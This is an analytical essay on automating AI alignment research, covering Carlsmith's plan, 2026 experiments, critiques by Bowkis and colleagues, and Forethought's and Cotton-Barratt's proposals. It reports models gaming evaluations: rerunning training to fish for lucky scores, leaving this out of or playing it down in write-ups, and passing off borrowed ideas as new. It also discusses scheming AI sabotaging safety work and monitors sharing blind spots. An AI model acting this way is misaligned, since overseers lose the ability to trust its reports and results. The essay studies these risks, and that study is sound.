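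The April experiment is relevant to the later part of Carlsmith's plan. Anthropic chose the weak-teacher problem partly because a general solution could help people train AI to judge research that has no clear score. The failed production test matters here because a method that works only on small models and particular datasets can't provide that help.

Open-ended research has gone worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished AI paper and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

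In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Both write-ups presented borrowed ideas as new.

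This was capabilities research, so it is weak evidence of how good the models would be at alignment research. But models also fished for lucky results in the alignment experiments, where this accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found among 1,601 methods. In all these experiments, humans could catch the trick by checking the code or logs, or by running a fresh test. Readers of conceptual research may have little evidence beyond the write-up.

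### Can good studies add up to a wrong verdict?

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no AI is scheming to sabotage it. They consider a plan much like Carlsmith's, in which each generation of agents helps humans assess whether the next is scheming. If the assessment is reassuring, developers deploy the new agents and have them work on the generation after that.

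A safety assessment of a new AI has to give a probability that the AI is safe, and no benchmark measures that directly. Somebody has to judge how well the results of honesty tests, or of experiments on weaker models, apply to the new AI. They then have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly the second task can go wrong. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an AI isn't scheming, and each had a 20% chance of missing a schemer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss one is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI motives work, and the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that would make every study miss. Then the chance that all ten would miss a schemer is at least 5%, even if each study is competent.

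Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be worse with AI. Training an AI on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name from which the model could tell what the test was for. And copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. The August experiment had this last risk, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final review of suspected cheating. Its 2.4% cheating rate should therefore be treated as a minimum.

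Carlsmith is confident in normal science because it has a record of correcting errors over time. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this works only when people can survive the errors, and that a false assessment could lead a company to deploy an AI that leaves people no chance to correct the mistake. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made the related objection that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on the latter, because capabilities researchers can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue and can recover from their failures.

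Carlsmith's partial answer is that an alignment MVP would be far weaker than a superintelligence and might be unable to take over, in which case people could survive early mistakes. But this protection weakens as each generation becomes more capable, and the research also becomes harder for humans to follow.

They also disagree about how much of the work is conceptual. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case for an MVP is partly conceptual, but he is hopeful that humans can do most of that part. Bowkis and colleagues think that even in work that looks routine, agents make many judgement calls that affect the final verdict, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results. The 2026 experiments can't settle this, because none ended in an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest more direct tests, such as having an agent hide errors in a collection of research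 papers while a team of reviewers, with AI help, tries to find them.

### Complacency and delegation

Humans can stay involved in the research after they build an alignment MVP. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", when humans no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. Before hand-off, they could let automated research run and step in when they saw a problem.

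Human review works only if reviewers keep checking carefully. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce so much work that reviewers will feel pressure to rush. Chen and colleagues made their agents explain every method in a short paper before seeing its results, which makes each method easier to check, but a person would still have 1,601 papers to read. Early success could also make reviewers less careful. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a post on the Substack newsletter Implicit Assumptions, warns that handing research to AI of nearly human ability might seem fine at first, and that "it would be easy to get complacent". Carlsmith also lists complacency among the practical risks of AI for AI safety.

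Delegating safety research to AI agents is riskier when they choose the measures of success as well as trying to score well on them, because a hidden flaw in a measure would affect every later study that used it. Chen and colleagues recommend a safer arrangement in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find. This keeps people in charge of the work that AI has shown the least ability to do. But it also makes human judgement the slowest step, so a company in a close race would have a strong incentive to automate that too.

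## Will safety work be automated early enough, and what does Forethought propose?

An AI that could do trustworthy safety research would help little if it arrived too late or had too little computing power. Carlsmith raises three practical objections of this kind, about whether people would do AI for AI safety properly even if it is possible in principle.

### Late, rushed or underfunded

"Uneven capability arrival" means that the abilities needed for safety work come late, so AI speeds up capabilities research while people still do most safety research themselves. Carlsmith agreed, in reply to a comment on his follow-up essay, that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate, and said he was very worried about the least cautious developers pushing ahead too soon.

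"Inadequate time" could be a problem even if both sets of abilities arrived at the same time, because the capabilities loop might run too fast for anyone to finish the safety work. "Inadequate investment" would be a problem if a company had a capable AI and enough time to use it, but still devoted nearly all its computing power to products and its next model.

In the follow-up essay, Carlsmith says people may fail to get an alignment MVP because they lack data, since alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. They may also fail to put in what he calls "shlep", the tedious work, such as building an interface or fixing problems in training, that makes an AI good at a particular job. Once they have the MVP, they may fail to use it well because they are short of time, computing power, staff or attention from the company's leaders.

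Carlsmith says he has no "especially fancy" answer to these problems. He thinks people have to put in the effort, spend the money and create the time, though he warns that the lack of data could be a more fundamental barrier. Companies have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating AI's work in every field, but he points out that science in general may be automated too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

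This leaves open what anyone should do now to make the effort, money and time available.

### Bringing the useful tools forward

The research group Forethought published a partial answer on the same day as Carlsmith's essay. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that some AI applications would greatly reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They think people can speed up the development of these applications instead of waiting for general AI progress to produce them. Carlsmith had discussed his essay with Cotton-Barratt, and mentioned in a footnote that the pair had a forthcoming piece with a very similar view.

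They sort the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications help people see what is coming and decide what to do about it. Examples include forecasting, fact-checking and AI that helps with hard philosophical questions. Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements and keep them. On Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob described a negotiation in which each party has an AI delegate with information about its preferences. The delegates work through far more possible deals than human negotiators have time for, and bring back the best ones for people to accept or reject.

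Risk-targeted applications each deal with a specific danger. Vaintrob called this "slightly the cop-out cluster", since it takes in AI help with almost any work that matters for some particular risk, and mentioned AI for AI safety as the example people often bring up. Forethought gives three main examples:

- **Automated safety research.** If AI can do this early enough, safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems.
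- **Information security.** Better security makes it harder to steal powerful models and harder for a rogue model to copy itself out. With less theft, developers may also find it easier to agree not to race.
- **Pandemic monitoring.** AI could screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making dangerous viruses, and could detect an outbreak early enough to contain it.

### Why a few months might matter

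Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. Extra effort may bring popular or profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, but it might gain many months or even years for tools that are harder to imagine or sell.

Small gains can still matter if they change the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes able to automate capabilities research in month 12 and safety research in month 15, and that automation makes capabilities research four times as fast. In the three months between, developers would make 12 months of progress at the old pace, while safety researchers would do three months of work. Bringing the safety tools forward by three months would remove the gap. A short delay therefore does more harm when AI is advancing quickly,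 as METR found it was at Anthropic in 2026.

### Four levers, applied to safety research

To speed up the automation of a research field, Forethought first suggests collecting working notes and conversations as well as finished papers, so that future models can learn how researchers get to their results. This bears directly on Carlsmith's worry about scarce data. Forethought also recommends building benchmarks, because developers can train AIs to score well on them and tend to compete over the scores.

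Chen and colleagues could set agents to work on deception and jailbreaks in 2026 because other researchers had already published such benchmarks for both. Tests for conceptual research are harder to build, but Carlsmith suggests several ways to test whether people can judge such research with AI help. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find them. They could also ask an AI to forecast events from after its training data ends, or build a simulated civilisation and have AI predict what its inhabitants will do.

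The second lever is to build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and divides up its work, and to give the model extra training for a particular task. For safety research, this might be a system that lets an agent find past experiments, run new ones and send the results to a reviewer. The next generation of models may make such a system obsolete, but Forethought thinks it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or speeds up the production of good data.

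The third is the allocation of computing power. As AI takes over more research, progress in each area will depend increasingly on its share of computing power. Forethought therefore wants people to win over company leaders and governments in advance, which directly answers the objection about inadequate investment. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research has a similar effect.

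The fourth lever is removing barriers that have little to do with AI. A good tool doesn't help much if people don't trust it, its interface is poor or institutions aren't ready to adopt it. Safety researchers outside the big companies might also need access to models and secure places to run them. Vaintrob repeatedly raised concerns about adoption in the podcast, and suggested improving the platforms people already use or building tools for particular users who want the help.

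Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this area now, and that over half could reasonably be working on related projects by the time the applications are a big deal. It argues that such work can direct much larger amounts of AI labour, that few people are doing it, and that people can work in parallel without competing for a few political openings. These reasons support moving more people into the area, but they don't establish the 30% figure, which is best read as a rough judgement.

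### How the two schemes fit together

The clusters line up fairly well with Carlsmith's security factors:

| Security factor | Nearest cluster of tools | Uses that appear in both schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | Risk-targeted | Alignment research, cybersecurity, disease surveillance |
| Risk evaluation | Epistemic | Forecasting |
| Capability restraint | Coordination-enabling | Negotiation, checking that parties keep agreements |

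The main difference is that Forethought's scope is wider. Carlsmith is concerned only with the alignment problem, so he wants disease surveillance in case a rogue AI attacks with a biological weapon. Forethought also wants it in case people carry out such an attack. It also worries about moral mistakes, and about coordination tools that could help a small group seize power or make threats more credible. AI for philosophy is hard to place in the table. It belongs to the epistemic cluster, but it is also close to what Carlsmith calls conceptual alignment research, because Forethought wants it partly out of concern that poor philosophical foundations could make a superintelligent AI go badly wrong.

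Forethought's proposals affect when a tool arrives and how widely people use it, but none of them would stop a scheming AI from sabotaging safety work. Carlsmith focuses mostly on that problem and on evaluation, and offers much less on timing.

### Would this also speed up dangerous AI?

Carlsmith lists "capabilities externalities" among his lesser worries, meaning that work on AI for AI safety could also speed up AI progress in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) address the same concern and conclude that the effect is probably tiny for tools far from core AI research, such as automated negotiation. Such tools might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from more central work.

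Automated research is a harder case, because a system that can do research in one field may help automate another. Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with the benefit of the extra time the world would have if nobody built it. This is a sensible approach, but it doesn't provide an answer for alignment research, the application Carlsmith considers most important.

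Carlsmith has three replies. People can concentrate on using AI labour for safety once it exists, without making it arrive sooner. Speeding up a safety application will often be worthwhile if it overlaps little with capabilities research. And companies already spend so much on capabilities that anything safety researchers add is likely to be small.

A critic on LessWrong challenges this last kind of reasoning in *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, arguing that AI is bad at alignment research for many of the same reasons that it is bad at capabilities research, such as weakness at messy reasoning and at tasks without clear right answers. The critic doubts that a small group can easily improve these skills if the skills overlap with capabilities research and the easy gains in capabilities research are gone. Faster progress would also hurt work that AI cannot speed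 up much, such as campaigning for a pause.

A commenter who works on improving these skills replied that companies can spend billions and still neglect particular abilities. A speaker of Ainu, a language with few living speakers, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at doing so in English. Philosophy might be similar, because companies have little commercial reason to train for it. The commenter was more worried about skills that companies aren't trying to train but that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control it. Outsiders who worked on those skills could make a big difference for the worse.

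The Ainu argument is convincing for skills that companies neglect, but much less convincing for coding and running experiments, which companies want as much as safety researchers do. It also doesn't address the critic's second objection, that developers may be held back less by AI's lack of skill than by their inability to trust it. If so, making AI a better researcher won't help much.

### Will markets or better models swamp the effort?

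Outsiders may achieve very little by working on an AI ability that companies are going to improve anyway. Forethought accepts that companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or may respond to outside investment by doing less. Better AI may also make today's work trivial to repeat later. Work tied to one kind of model can become irrelevant, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived.

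Its answer is that a gain doesn't have to last if it comes at a crucial time. People can also choose applications that markets neglect, or work that will be slow to automate because it needs human input. A good dataset should stay useful for longer than scaffolding built for one model. In the podcast, the host doubted that people worried about existential risk could add much to the huge cybersecurity industry. Vaintrob replied that governments were clearly underinvesting in it, and that some biology companies were too. The host then suggested that getting good tools adopted might be easier than speeding up their development. Vaintrob was unsure, but thought that speeding up development was probably not especially hard.

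Carlsmith has a related worry about "premature effort", where people might waste time automating work that would have been far easier with slightly better AI. He accepts that people need to watch out for this, but doesn't propose how to divide effort between automating safety work and doing it directly. Forethought even sees an advantage in waiting, since people can leave some tasks for cheap AI to do later and work on something else now.

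Rapid progress makes this choice harder because it raises the value of having a tool ready in time but also makes the tool go out of date sooner. The agents that Chen and colleagues built ran on a general-purpose model and gained nothing from human ideas, so improvements in general models may well outweigh efforts to make AI better at that kind of research. But the agents still needed people to supply the benchmarks, so building benchmarks seems a safer use of effort.

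### Why speed up the good instead of slowing the bad?

Forethought prefers speeding up helpful applications because it is more cooperative and easier than slowing development. Almost everyone can support a useful tool, while delaying a technology creates opponents and often has downsides. One group can also build a tool without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown fails if a single determined developer carries on.

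This is a good argument about what a small organisation can achieve, but the second reason applies to dangerous technology too. Anyone can speed that up without permission, and capabilities developers have much more money. Outsiders can't really use the compute lever alone either, because the companies decide where their chips go. Forethought still wants some effort spent on slowing risky developments, but considers this less promising and less neglected. Carlsmith puts more weight on restraint, because rushing automated alignment research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. Better tools can help with uneven arrival, but if the whole process takes only a few months, people will probably need a slowdown as well.

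### Which kind of alignment work needs the push?

By November 2026, Cotton-Barratt had a more specific view of where to direct the effort. His *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) adds a third category to empirical and conceptual research. He calls it "direct alignment work", which means making a particular AI system more aligned. For example, AI could check the data and tasks used to train a system, or monitor the system during training. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

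Cotton-Barratt does not think speeding up the automation of empirical safety research is a priority, because it takes nearly the same skills as capabilities research and companies will automate it anyway. David Demitri Africa made a compatible forecast in March 2026. In his moderate scenario, AI can handle tasks that take about a week by mid-2027, which is enough to automate open-ended empirical work but not a full research cycle.

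Cotton-Barratt would rather have people prepare what the automated experimenters will need, above all better measures of alignment. He also thinks that speeding up the automation of conceptual research, by collecting training data and designing benchmarks, is probably good despite some danger. For direct work, he wants people to design ways for AI to take a more active part in its own alignment. In the most ambitious version, an AI that already cares somewhat about being aligned would think about how its training should change it, instead of just being optimized for a score. He admits that it would be hard to know whether the AI's initial motives were good enough. This approach would give a scheming AI influence over its own training.

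This is compatible with Carlsmith's plan to automate empirical research first and use it to make conceptual research trustworthy. Carlsmith describes the order in which the work becomes possible, while Cotton-Barratt asks where extra human effort would change the outcome. Both expect automated empirical research to come first and consider it useful. Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical and direct work can keep AI systems safe for long enough to automate conceptual research, and that anyone who automates conceptual research well has more or less solved the problem.

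Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt disagree about who will design the tests. Carlsmith counts inventing new ways to test oversight as empirical research, so he expects automated empirical researchers to help with it. Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual work, and thinks AI could automate the rest of empirical research without automating that part. The 2026 alignment experiments give Carlsmith's expectation little support so far, because humans chose the measures of success.

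If Cotton-Barratt is right, the problem of uneven arrival mostly concerns conceptual work, and people can't count on the first wave of automated researchers to fix it. Better metrics would help, but Cotton-Barratt warns that people may become better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Agents that optimize hard for the best available score could then produce a less aligned AI than developers would by following their own best judgement about how to train it.
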